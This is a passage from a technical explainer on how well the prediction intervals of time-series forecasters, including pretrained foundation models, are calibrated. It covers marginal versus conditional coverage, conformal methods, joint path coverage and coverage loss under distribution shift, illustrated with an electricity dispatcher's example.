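The rule depends on honest and complete declarations, and it does not cover a less direct leak. A model pretrained on series that run past 2020 may have learned how the pandemic affected demand, even if it never saw the test series. The safest check for a company choosing a forecaster is to test it on the company's own data from after the model's release.

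## What can a good average coverage figure hide?

Suppose the dispatcher's company tests a year of 90% bands on held-out data and finds that they contained 90% of the hourly outcomes. In 80% of the hours demand was calm, and the bands contained 98% of outcomes. The other 20% were difficult hours, such as storms, cold snaps and public holidays, and there the bands contained only 58%. The average is still exactly on target:

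0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%

In the difficult hours, demand fell outside the band 42% of the time instead of 10%, and those hours accounted for 84% of the year's misses.

A band with the same width in every hour can produce these figures. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 MW in calm hours and 11.5 MW in difficult ones, a band of ±9.3 MW covers 98% of calm hours and 58% of difficult ones. Correct 90% bands would be ±6.6 MW in calm hours and ±18.9 MW in difficult ones. Their average over the year is about ±9 MW, so the company could repair the bands without widening them on average.

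### Marginal, conditional and local coverage

Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all cases, which is 90% here. Conditional coverage is coverage within a particular situation, here 98% or 58%. If X is all the information available at the time of the forecast, Y is the outcome and C(X) is the band, then:

- marginal coverage is P(Y in C(X))
- conditional coverage is P(Y in C(X) | X = x), for each situation x

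Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells each patient the range by which a drug should lower their blood pressure. These ranges could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total and the ranges are right for everyone else.

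Local coverage is coverage over a short moving window of time, such as the past week. It groups hours by date instead of by situation, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to label. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) shows 80% bands whose coverage varied with the seasons and at times dropped below 60%. But local coverage can miss a problem that recurs within every window. If the company's difficult hours all fall in a few stormy weeks, coverage drops to about 58% in those weeks, but if they are the five evening peak hours of every day, coverage is about 90% every week.

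A dispatcher deciding how much reserve to hold for a stormy evening needs conditional coverage, because the decision is about that evening. Marginal coverage describes the whole year, so it is more useful to a manager choosing between forecasting products. Local coverage is most useful during operation, as a warning that something has changed.

### Why nobody can guarantee conditional coverage

Barber and colleagues studied coverage guarantees that hold for any distribution of the data. Simple methods can guarantee marginal coverage in this sense if the test cases come from the same distribution as the earlier data. But earlier proofs by Vladimir Vovk, and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, show that any method that guarantees exact conditional coverage for every distribution must produce bands of infinite average width at almost every value of a continuous input.

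This is because the company almost never has an earlier hour with exactly the same temperature, wind speed and load history, only similar ones. Unless we assume that similar hours behave similarly, the data cannot rule out a sudden jump in demand at exactly these values, and only an unlimited band is sure to cover such a jump. A useless method can still meet the requirement at the 90% level by showing a band that contains every possible number nine times out of ten and an empty band the tenth time.

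A weaker goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A simple way to achieve this is to widen the band until it covers 99.5% of all cases instead of 95%. Then, even if every miss falls in one group with 10% of the cases, that group's miss rate is 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group.

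For an 80% band and the same 10% groups, the dispatcher would need 98% marginal coverage. If the errors are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 6 MW, the band would widen from about 15 MW to 28 MW.

The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee without assumptions, but a particular model may still have good conditional coverage. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) prove that the gap between conditional and nominal coverage shrinks as data accumulate, under the mild assumptions that the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and that the distribution of errors varies smoothly with conditions. The gap shrinks slowly, though. Even under their most favourable smoothness assumption, halving the main term of their bound on the gap takes about 8 times as much data when one variable describes the conditions, 16 times with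 two, and 128 times with five.

### Coverage by chosen groups

Barber and colleagues show that a guarantee becomes practical if people choose a limited set of groups in advance. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which in its simplest form sets the half-width of a 90% band to roughly the error that 90% of held-out cases did not exceed. Their version does this separately for each group, for example evenings and storms. A stormy evening belongs to both groups, so it gets the wider of the two bands. Each group needs enough held-out cases, and the guarantee assumes that the order of the cases carries no information, which is not true of most time series.

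He and Yang's method, TRACK, gives more weight to past errors made under conditions like the present ones and sets the band from those weighted errors. This avoids hard boundaries between groups. They compared it with standard conformal prediction, which uses much the same width in all conditions. They divided the cases into four regions by whether each of two input variables was low or high. All the bands below have a nominal coverage of 90%, and each dataset has its own unit of width.

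| Data | Method | Overall coverage | Lowest region | Highest region | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, uneven noise | Standard | 89.8% | 70.6% | 99.5% | 4.58 |
| | TRACK | 90.1% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |
| Texas wind farm | Standard | 92.3% | 79.1% | 95.0% | 73.7 |
| | TRACK | 90.7% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 65.0 |
| Washington bike rentals | Standard | 90.3% | 80.7% | 100% | 1.43 |
| | TRACK | 89.8% | 88.4% | 91.0% | 1.26 |

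The overall figures don't show the difference between the methods. TRACK's bands are also narrower on average, as in the dispatcher's example. TRACK did less well in a harder simulation with changing volatility, where its coverage was about 85% and 87% at the two extremes of the input variable. It has little data to learn from at the extremes because few past cases resemble them.

Grouping helps only if the groups capture something the forecasting model misses. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) tests 90% bands for the electricity use of data centres. With a correction based on recent errors, coverage was 93.9% in calm periods, 89.5% in active ones and 87.3% in volatile ones. Making the correction depend on the type of period brought all three to between 88.0% and 88.4%. But for a neural network that already took current conditions into account, the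 correction changed coverage by less than one percentage point and widened the day-ahead band from 10.9 to 12.6 kilowatts.

Groups also have to be based on information available in advance. *The Cost of Coverage* (2026) examines day-ahead 90% bands for two British wind farms. A single correction gave about 90% coverage overall, but several models covered too much in low winds and too little in high winds. Separate corrections for each forecast wind regime raised coverage in forecast high winds to 87–92%, with bands 2–4% narrower on average. But in 16% of the periods that turned out to have high winds, the weather forecast had predicted average winds. Coverage in those periods was about 55%, with or without the separate corrections.

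Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because the selection picks out periods in which the weather forecast was wrong, and even an ideal band misses more often in periods chosen that way afterward. A fair test of conditional coverage therefore uses forecast wind, not actual wind. The figure still matters to an operator because high-wind periods, though rare, accounted for over a third of the energy that fell outside the single-correction bands.

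### Splitting the interval score

People can check coverage only for groups they have thought of. Allen and colleagues split the interval score into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration without naming groups, because they sort the cases by the band itself. The aim is what they call auto-calibration, which means that among all the occasions when the forecaster issued a particular band, the right share of outcomes fell below it and the right share above it.

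Because exactly the same band rarely appears twice, Allen and colleagues estimate this with isotonic regression, which assumes only that higher bands tend to go with higher outcomes. The regression gives each forecast a corrected band, which they use to compute the miscalibration term. They advise using at least 500 effectively independent cases. The method also works poorly when many bands sit inside one another, because it cannot rank a wide band against a narrow one with the same centre.

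Allen and colleagues applied the split to eight prediction methods on three datasets. Coverage was between 87% and 91% throughout, close to the 90% target, but the miscalibration term was always above zero. Two methods for predicting the number of comments on Facebook posts had similar coverage and width but very different interval scores. A locally adjusted random forest had 90% coverage, an average width of 1.62, and a score of 7.56, while a quantile neural network had 89% coverage, a width of 1.57, and a score of 4.34. Subtracting the width from the score leaves the penalty for outcomes outside the bands, which was more than twice as large for the random forest (5.94) as for the neural network (2.77). On the smallest dataset, most methods scored worse than a single fixed band would have, but this result is less certain because the dataset has only 433 test cases, fewer than the recommended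 minimum.

The split can show zero miscalibration even when a band is too wide in calm hours and too narrow in difficult ones. Suppose that difficult hours are equally common at every level of forecast demand. The dispatcher's ±9.3 MW band is then the same in calm and difficult hours, and among all hours with the same band, 90% of outcomes fall inside, so the band is auto-calibrated and its miscalibration term is zero. Its average interval score is about 30, while bands with the correct width for each kind of hour would score about 23. Allen and colleagues note that the split can use more information than the band alone, which for the dispatcher could mean adding a storm forecast.

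### Training for uniform calibration

Developers can also train a network to cover different series evenly. Ordinary pinball loss rewards good average performance over the training data, so a network can achieve a low loss even if its intervals cover too much for some series and too little for others. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) train networks for uniform calibration, which means correct coverage for every process in a chosen family, not just on average.

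Their test family consists of simulated series in which each value depends on the previous five plus random noise. In each training step they draw many such processes, then generate many separate histories from each one. With repeated histories they can count how often the outcome falls below the predicted quantile for that particular process. The training loss for level q is:

loss = pinball loss + λ × average over processes of (coverage − q)²

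The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number of hits changes in jumps, which gradient-based training cannot use, so a smooth approximation replaces it.

A network trained on pinball loss alone had the right coverage of the 0.95 quantile on average, but its coverage varied systematically with how strongly consecutive values were linked. Adding a penalty to the loss made coverage nearly constant, with negligible loss of accuracy.

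This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the developers know the family of processes and can simulate it. A real electricity system has only one history, so nobody can rerun it to count hits. Uniform calibration in this sense is also still an average over all the hours of each process. In a family with calm and stormy periods, every process could have 90% coverage overall and still have 58% in storms, unless the developers also penalized low coverage in storms.

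### Will the whole path stay inside the band?

Everything so far concerns one future value at a time. A dispatcher watching demand move across the chart wants to know whether its whole path will stay inside the band. Joint coverage is the share of paths that stay inside the band from start to finish.

If a band has 90% coverage at each of 16 steps and the misses are independent, its joint coverage, the chance that it covers all 16 steps, is 0.9^16, or about 19%. The table shows how much correlated errors raise this figure, assuming bell-shaped errors with the same correlation between every pair of steps.

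| Correlation between errors | Paths that stay inside for all 16 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 64% |
| 1 | 90% |

The average number of misses per path is 1.6 in every row. Correlation between steps only changes how the misses are distributed across paths. With no correlation, four paths in five leave the band, usually for a step or two. With perfect correlation, nine paths in ten never leave it, and the tenth is outside for all 16 steps.

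An operator who expects nine paths in ten to stay inside the bands will see far more leave, even if the bands are perfectly calibrated, and may stop trusting them. An operator who treats the upper edge as a ceiling for the whole evening will hold too little reserve. Strong correlation over time is also a risk, because a path that has left the band will probably stay out for a while.

In the simulations by Montero-Manso and Scharth, bands with 95% coverage at each step contained the whole path only about 75.5% of the time. A network they trained on whole paths reached 95%.

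Some jobs don't need joint coverage. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the example of a telecom operator who adjusts capacity at each time step and can use a separate band for each one. A dam manager scheduling a week of releases, however, needs a band that holds for the entire week.

The simplest way to get a band that contains the whole path is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed miss rate by the number of steps. For 90% joint coverage over 16 steps, each step needs a 99.4% band, which is about two-thirds wider than a 90% band if errors are bell-shaped. This requires quantiles at about 0.003 and 0.997, which are outside the range of even Chronos-2's 21 levels. The correction works for any pattern of dependence between steps, so its bands are usually wider than necessary. On the Texas wind data, He and Yang found that Bonferroni regions for ten hours ahead contained 97.8% of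 paths instead of 90%. The regions from their own method contained 90.4% and were about 13% smaller per step. But these regions are ellipsoids, so a chart cannot show them as a band with an upper and lower limit for each hour.

Sampled paths can be used to draw a band that accounts for the dependence between forecast steps. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a method that finds each path's largest deviation from the centre, relative to the typical spread at that step, and widens the band until 90% of paths fit inside. The band's accuracy depends on the sampled paths, so the band too needs checking on held-out data.

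*PathFM* (2026) introduces a model that generates whole paths directly. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) starts with models that forecast each step separately, then adds the dependence between steps with a copula, a function that links separate distributions into a joint one.

### What a coverage report should contain

A coverage report should give the overall figure and then break it down by regime, horizon, season and closeness to an alarm limit. Each line needs the number of cases and separate counts of outcomes above and below the band.

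Coverage should be reported for regimes that the operator can recognize when the forecast arrives, such as periods with a storm warning or high recent volatility. A separate line for regimes identified afterward helps estimate the effect of surprises, but even an ideal forecaster would fall short of its nominal coverage in those regimes.

The horizon breakdown should include joint coverage if operators use the band to follow a path over time. Coverage can also be nearly the same at every horizon and still miss its target. In *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026), the existing methods' 95% bands for sunlight covered only 89.5–92.3% of outcomes across the horizons tested.

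A report that breaks coverage down by season should also break it down by time of day, since errors often follow a daily cycle. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts from published intervals for a US power system that were already fairly wide around midday and too narrow in the early morning and evening. A uniform correction widened the intervals at every hour, while a correction that took the hour into account widened the morning and evening intervals and often narrowed the midday ones.

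Splitting forecasts by several conditions at once quickly makes the groups small. A year of day-ahead forecasts for 18:00 has 365 cases, and splitting them by four seasons and three regimes leaves about 30 in each group, of which a 90% band is expected to miss only three. It is better to report each breakdown separately and combine two only for a particular reason. Even then, if a report has 40 groups, about two will fall outside their normal range by chance.

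Coverage matters most for decisions near an alarm limit, where a yearly average is least likely to reveal a problem. If the dispatcher's band runs from 60 to 75 MW, demand 5 MW above the band changes nothing, but if the upper edge is at 98 MW, the same miss overloads the 100 MW line. Suppose the upper edge comes within 5 MW of the limit in 300 of the year's 8,760 hours, and coverage in those hours is 60% instead of 90%. The yearly figure falls by only one percentage point. The company should therefore report coverage for those 300 hours separately, selecting them by the forecast band and not by actual demand. It should also give a separate count of misses above the upper edge.

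## How well calibrated are the intervals when conditions have not changed?

Even when the test data come from the same conditions as the training data, intervals tend to be too narrow. For large pretrained forecasters, the shortfall in coverage is usually a few percentage points. For networks trained on one small dataset, and for long forecasts built from many short passes, the shortfall can be 15 points or more.

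### Why the right model still falls short

The 86% coverage that Bai and colleagues derived for a 0.9 quantile is one case of a general formula. If the true quantile is linear in d input variables and the model has n training examples, the coverage of a fitted quantile at a level α above 0.5 is roughly

α − (α − 1/2) × d/n

With ten examples per variable, d/n is 0.1, which gives the 86%. The approximation holds for almost any noise distribution, provided d/n is small.

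Bai and colleagues proved this for single quantiles and expect the same of bands. Lower quantiles err by the same amount in the other direction, so a band loses coverage at both edges. For a band with nominal coverage s, adding up the two losses leaves about

s × (1 − d/n)

An 80% band would then contain about 72% of outcomes with ten examples per variable, and about 79% with a hundred.

The loss occurs because outcomes become rarer further from the centre of the distribution, so raising the upper edge adds less coverage than lowering it by the same amount removes. Suppose that errors in the coefficients put the dispatcher's upper edge 3 MW too high on half of all evenings and 3 MW too low on the other half. Demand varies around the median forecast in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 MW, so the correct 0.9 quantile is 7.7 MW above the median. Coverage rises from 90% to 96.3% on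 evenings when the edge is too high and falls to 78.3% when it is too low. Average coverage is therefore 87.3%, even though the edge is correct on average.

The model also has an intercept, which shifts the edge of the interval by the same amount every evening. An error in the intercept can raise or lower coverage, depending on the noise, but in the setting that Bai and colleagues analysed, the net effect is always lower coverage.

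Their simulations with 100 input variables matched the theory closely, but the shortfall in coverage was smaller in real data on medical spending. With five training examples per variable, a linear model of the 0.9 quantile covered 87.2% of test outcomes, a shortfall of about 3 points compared with the 8 predicted by the approximate formula. To check whether the shortfall arose because the linear model was wrong for these data, they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated by a linear model. Coverage was nearly the same, at 87.0%, so estimation error alone is enough to explain the shortfall.

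### Networks that fit a small dataset too closely

Networks did much worse than linear models in the same 2021 study. Bai and colleagues trained several networks with the pinball loss at the 0.9 level on six public datasets. They split each dataset at random, so a change in conditions cannot explain the results. The table gives the percentage of test outcomes below the fitted 0.9 quantile, which should be 90. The width is the number of units in each hidden layer.

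| Dataset | Training examples | Linear model | Network, width 64 | Network, width 512 | Width 512, only last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Student achievement | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Bike rentals | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| Medical spending, panel 20 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
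| Medical spending, panel 21 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The wider network had lower coverage than the narrower one on every dataset. On the crime data it had about 315,000 adjustable weights, or nearly 200 for each training example. Freezing all its layers except the last brought coverage back to between 88% and 90%, so the low coverage came from the number of adjustable weights rather than the network's total size. More data improved coverage, but the number of inputs mattered too. Coverage was lower on the medical datasets than on the bike dataset, even though the medical datasets are larger, perhaps because they have 139 input variables and the bike data has only 18.

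A network with enough weights can fit every training outcome closely. Its pinball loss is then near zero at every quantile level, so training pulls the 0.1 and 0.9 edges toward the same points and the band between them narrows toward zero width. In the extreme case of a linear model with many more variables than examples, Bai and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads to a fit that passes exactly through the training data and has about 50% coverage, whatever the chosen quantile level. Since the fit doesn't depend on the level, both edges of an 80% band would coincide, leaving it with no width.

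### Pretrained forecasters on familiar data

Time-series foundation models are far larger than these networks but much better calibrated. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler and colleagues measured the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), the average gap between nominal and actual quantile levels. They tested five foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong), each forecasting 64 steps ahead without further training.

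| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Reported crime, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Retail sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| US patents, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

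On the first four datasets, the foundation models' quantiles were off by about 5 points or less. On heart rate, four of the five models were off by slightly more than 5 points. No model was best throughout. Calibration usually got worse as the models forecast further ahead, but on reviews, sales and crime the error was still near or below 5% at the 64th step.

Adler and colleagues also compared the average coverage of the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% bands, which should be 50%. On five datasets, the foundation models' average coverage was between 39% and 56%, with no consistent tendency for the bands to be too narrow or too wide. The exception was patents, where the foundation models averaged between 30% and 47%, and N-BEATS only 18%. The patent forecasts cover 64 months, so the assumption of unchanged conditions is also least safe for this dataset.

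The glucose results show that good calibration does not require accurate forecasts. The foundation models' median forecasts missed by about six times the typical change between consecutive five-minute readings, which is poor even for a horizon of more than five hours. But their intervals were roughly as wide as the spread of the actual readings, so coverage was close to nominal. An operator could rely on the stated percentage but would learn little about where glucose was heading. ARIMA had the best weighted quantile loss on these data, but its intervals were about twice as wide as the foundation models' and its calibration error was roughly three to five times as large.

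However, ARIMA is a weaker baseline than it looks, which could explain part of the foundation models' lead over it. As a control, the team generated a series of pure random noise, for which ARIMA is in principle a perfect model. ARIMA's bands were about twice as wide as they should have been, and its calibration error was 0.122, against at most 0.012 for the foundation models. The spread of pure noise is easy to estimate from more than a thousand observations, so the problem may be how the software computed the bands.

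N-BEATS failed more like the small networks of 2021. Its bands were too wide on most of the real datasets but too narrow on two synthetic series, where it had only the first 1,440 values to learn from. On a process in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, its four bands contained 24% of outcomes on average instead of 50%. The foundation models' bands contained between 46% and 52%. The process never changed, so the failure comes from what the network learned.

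The amount and variety of training data are a more likely reason that foundation models avoid overconfidence than the quantile loss they are trained to minimize. Adler and colleagues suggest the loss is responsible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2021 networks and the best N-BEATS configurations used it too. Meyer and colleagues trained t0-alpha, which has 102 million weights, on a collection with about 150 billion values to forecast, or roughly 1,500 per weight. Most of these values are synthetic, and neighbouring ones are not independent, but the ratio is still the reverse of the one in the crime experiment. A company that applies such a model unchanged also avoids fitting the weights to the noise in its own short record.

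Fine-tuning removes that protection. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner et al., 2026) compared six pretrained forecasters with decision-tree models on 54 energy datasets, covering demand, generation, prices and grid flows one to three days ahead. Without fine-tuning, Chronos-2 had a median error, as a fraction of each series' typical size, of 0.472 with weather and calendar inputs and 0.573 without them. After fine-tuning on one target series per dataset, it was 0.599. For national and industrial electricity load, the error rose from about 0.04 to 0.14. Fine-tuning helped on some series, however, and the fine-tuned model had the lowest error in more individual experiments than any other model.

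Obermeier and colleagues list overfitting and the loss of what the model had learned in pretraining as possible causes. They note that the developers of Chronos-2 recommend fine-tuning only on collections of about a hundred series or more. These figures measure error, not coverage, but overfitting also narrows intervals, so a company that fine-tunes a model should recheck its coverage afterward.

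The favourable results have limits. Adler and colleagues tested models only on single series without extra inputs, without fine-tuning, and at the nine deciles. They left fine-tuning, forecasting related series together, and changes in conditions for further work. Their figures measure marginal coverage, which is averaged over all conditions, so coverage in storms or at peak hours could differ.

### Bands that do not come from quantiles

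Adler and colleagues kept the main body of each foundation model fixed and trained four replacement output layers on the same separate dataset. The layers produced quantiles, a normal distribution, a Student-t distribution and a mixture of four distributions. The quantile, Student-t and mixture layers had very similar calibration on every dataset. The normal layer was clearly worse in most cases, and its intervals were consistently too wide.

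Adler and colleagues attribute this to the normal distribution's limited flexibility. This could happen when a series has occasional extreme values, because a normal distribution can accommodate them only with a large standard deviation, which also widens the central 20% and 50% bands, where ordinary values lie.

So a quantile layer is not necessary for good calibration. Nor does a quantile label on an output guarantee that the number is a quantile, as two of the tree-based baselines in the FETS benchmark illustrate:

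- For the random forest, Obermeier and colleagues trained a separate forest for each quantile level, but each one minimized squared error and therefore predicted a mean. The 0.1 and 0.9 forecasts differ only because the team tuned the settings of each forest separately.
- For one version of XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, the software could not combine the quantile loss with forecasting several steps at once. The team used squared error there too, so all its quantile levels are the same number and its 80% band has no width.

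Obermeier and colleagues flag both problems and advise caution with the random forest's probabilistic scores. Chronos-2 came first in their ranking by a normalized CRPS, but because of these problems the ranking overstates the advantage of foundation models over tree-based methods in general. Chronos-2 also came first in the ranking by error of the median forecast, which does not depend on the bands. A company that inherits an older forecasting system can check for the same fault by asking which loss the developers used for the upper and lower edges of the bands.

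### Forecasts that use their own output

Long forecasts can lose coverage even if the model is perfect for a single pass. Suppose again that demand changes each hour by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 MW, but the dispatcher now wants a 256-hour forecast. The model forecasts 64 hours at a time and uses its median forecast as input to the next pass. The correct 80% band at hour 256 is ±20.5 MW. The fourth pass's band is computed as if the forecast for hour 192 were the true value, so it is only ±10.3 MW at hour 256. That band contains the outcome 48% of the time.

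Coverage is worse at the beginning of the pass. At hour 193 the band is ±1.3 MW instead of ±17.8 MW, and its coverage is about 7%. With 16-hour passes, coverage at hour 256 would be 25%. A series that quickly returns to a normal level would lose less coverage, because its uncertainty stops growing after a few hours.

Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM feed back a single value in this way by default. Adler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this harms probabilistic forecasts. They compared two remedies on forecasts of 256 steps. One is the branching method of Moirai 2.0, which keeps a separate history for each quantile. The other generates 100 paths, each extended with values drawn at random from the forecast distribution. The researchers varied the length of each pass and left out the patent and heart-rate data, which were too short.

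Shorter passes gave worse calibration with both methods. With branching and passes of 16 or 32 steps, coverage often fell short by more than 15 percentage points on average. Random paths did better than branching at the same pass length, but every model that used its own forecasts as input was still overconfident. One likely reason is that the random draws for different steps within a pass are independent. In real data, a high hour tends to follow another high hour, but in the drawn paths highs and lows partly cancel, so the paths stay too close together.

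TiRex and YingLong can forecast all 256 steps without this feedback. They tended to be better calibrated, were not markedly overconfident and needed much less computation. For an operator who needs a week of hourly values, the number of steps a model can forecast in one pass is therefore worth checking before its benchmark rank.

The standard XGBoost model in the FETS benchmark, by contrast, forecasts one step at a time, so it needs 96 to 288 rounds for horizons of one to three days. If such a system feeds back a point forecast, its bands stay too narrow for the reason above. If each quantile model instead feeds back its own output, the bands become too wide. In the example with random hourly changes, an upper edge that rises by its 0.9 quantile in every round would be about ten times as far from the median as it should be after 96 rounds, because this amounts to 96 unusually high steps in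 a row.

A small gap in an accuracy score can hide a large gap in coverage, as it did for the dispatcher's overconfident model. Meyer and colleagues had t0-alpha forecast 3,072 steps on seven datasets, in passes of 1,024. Feeding back the median gave a CRPS only about 5% worse on average than keeping one path per quantile, but they did not report coverage. Giving the model fresh observations every 1,024 steps removed about 30% of extra loss, far more than any choice of feedback method, so an operator who can reissue the forecast as data arrive should do that first.

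### Coverage of recent models

Meyer and colleagues reported the coverage of t0-alpha's prediction intervals on the 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval benchmark. Pooled over all forecast steps, the 80% interval contained 78.4% of outcomes and the 50% interval contained 47.8%. Exactly half of the outcomes fell below the median forecast. At all eleven quantile levels they checked, from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of outcomes below the forecast quantile was within 1.4 percentage points of the nominal level.

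The pooled figures slightly overstate how well the quantiles are calibrated. When every dataset counts equally, coverage for the quantiles from 0.2 upward is 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points too low. The quantiles are too low on the datasets with few forecast steps, which hardly affect the pooled result.

Three other models were put through the same check on a subset of 12 tasks. The figures below for the 98% intervals are the share of outcomes under the 0.99 quantile minus the share under the 0.01 quantile.

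| Model | 50% band | 80% band | 98% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, with added tails | 51.3% | 79.8% | 96.8% |
| TiRex | 50.9% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Toto, first version | 46.7% | 78.3% | 96.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 43.9% | 74.4% | 97.5% |

Chronos-2 had the best coverage at the extremes, which it learns directly, and the worst in the middle. Its error was also lopsided, since outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile 15.8% of the time, which means they rose above its 0.9 quantile only about 10% of the time. A dispatcher worried about high demand would have found the upper edge accurate on average, but one selling surplus power would have faced low demand more often than the interval implied.

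TiRex's 98% band is no wider than its 80% band because its software returns the 0.9 quantile for any higher level. The released t0-alpha software does the same. Meyer and colleagues tested a fix that needs no training, in which they extended each tail with an exponential curve through the two outermost quantiles the model produces. If the dispatcher's 0.75 quantile is 96 MW and the 0.9 quantile is 100 MW, the curve puts the 0.99 quantile at about 110 MW.

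Over all 97 tasks, the extended 0.95 quantile covered 94.8% of outcomes. The extended 0.99 quantile covered 98.4%, so outcomes exceeded it 1.6% of the time instead of 1%. This is still better than one would expect from Perez-Diaz and colleagues' warnings about extrapolated quantiles. The successor model, t0-beta, learns 21 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, so it doesn't need the extension at those levels.

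Coverage was lower for most models in a test closer to an operator's work. For the same report, the company Macrocosm evaluated day-ahead forecasts of hourly Texas electricity prices from January 2024 to May 2026. The models received 21 additional inputs, including load, outages and weather. The 80% band contained 82% of prices for TimesFM-3, 81% for TimesFM-2.5, and between 74% and 76% for the other four models.

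The accuracy of the central forecast was a poor predictor of coverage. Chronos-2 had the second-lowest average error, $13.90 per megawatt-hour, and 75% coverage. TimesFM-2.5 had the highest error of the six models, $16.76, but its coverage almost matched the nominal level. In Macrocosm's single-day examples, t0-beta's band contained some price peaks but missed extreme spikes. The test period included two named winter storms, but the published coverage figures do not separate storm days from ordinary ones.

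## Why do intervals stay narrow when conditions change?

A network learns the width of its quantile interval from past outcomes, and nothing in the pinball loss makes the interval widen when the inputs are unfamiliar or the outcomes start to behave differently. When conditions don't change, the coverage of pretrained forecasters is usually within a few percentage points of nominal. After a change, coverage can fall short by 30 or even 50 points, while the interval on the operator's chart looks about as wide as before.

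### Width is a learned output

Suppose the dispatcher's network trained on evenings between −5 °C and 30 °C, and tomorrow evening will be −15 °C. The pinball loss adds up errors over the training evenings, and none of them was that cold. Two networks could give the same bands on every training evening but bands of 10 MW and 100 MW at −15 °C. Their losses would be identical, so training cannot favour the wider band. The network still outputs a band for the cold evening, but that band depends on how its architecture extends patterns it learned from warmer evenings.

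When conditions fall outside the training data, decision trees repeat the values of the nearest training cases. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) trained models on simulated buildings with up to 25% glazing, then had them predict the heating load of buildings with 40%. A quantile forest, which reads its quantiles off the training cases that most resemble the new one, predicted 22.8 kWh/m² on average, the value it had learned at 25% glazing. The true average was 25.4. Its 95% interval came from the same training cases and covered 2% of outcomes. Most neural networks instead continue along straight lines, so the centre of their interval may land closer to the truth or much further away, but its width still depends on data from the training conditions.

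Quantile intervals leave out epistemic uncertainty. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (2018) describes capturing it as learning which regions of the input space the training data left unexplored. Chung and colleagues explain that a quantile model gives only its current best estimate of how outcomes are distributed, so any doubt about that estimate has to be measured another way, for example by the disagreement between several models.

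Lawal and colleagues measured the consequences on seven engineering datasets, including power-plant output, ship-hull resistance and engine wear. The first test used cases from the same conditions as the training data. For a "soft" shift, most test cases came from one end of a physical variable such as temperature, within the training range. For a "hard" shift, all cases came from outside that range or from a new regime, such as an engine fault absent from training. The table gives averages for the three methods that predict quantiles directly. The intervals are nominally 95%, and errors and widths are percentages of the full range of the outcome.

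| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Error, no shift | Error, hard shift | Band width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 5% | 39% | 27% |
| Boosted trees | 81% | 81% | 48% | 5% | 19% | 25% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 5% | 19% | 26% |

Under hard shift, the network's typical error was 39% of the range, but its band extended only about 13% on either side of the centre. Methods designed to represent ignorance generally did somewhat better. Even so, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for all 11 methods that always gave an interval.

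### What a fixed band loses

A band can lose coverage without changing. Suppose the dispatcher's forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 MW. The correct 90% band then extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 9.9 MW, on either side of the centre. Now conditions change, but the band's centre and width stay the same.

| Change | Coverage | Outcomes above the band | Outcomes below the band | Half-width needed for 90% |
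|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% | 9.9 MW |
| Level rises by one standard deviation | 74% | 26% | 0.4% | 13.7 MW |
| Level rises by two standard deviations | 36% | 64% | almost none | 19.7 MW |
| Noise doubles | 59% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 19.7 MW |

A new cold store that draws 6 MW would produce the results in the second row. Coverage falls by 16 points, but the share of evenings when load exceeds the interval's upper edge, and reserve must meet the excess, rises fivefold.

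The last column shows that the right correction depends on what changed. If the level has moved, re-centring the original ±9.9 MW band restores 90% coverage, but if the noise has doubled, the band must be twice as wide. Misses on one side suggest a change in level, and misses on both sides suggest more noise.

Real forecasting models are rarely this rigid. A model that uses recent demand as an input will adjust to the cold store after a few days, and the centre of its forecast will move up. The table applies to the period before that adjustment, or to a model whose inputs don't reflect the change.

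### Which changes show in the inputs?

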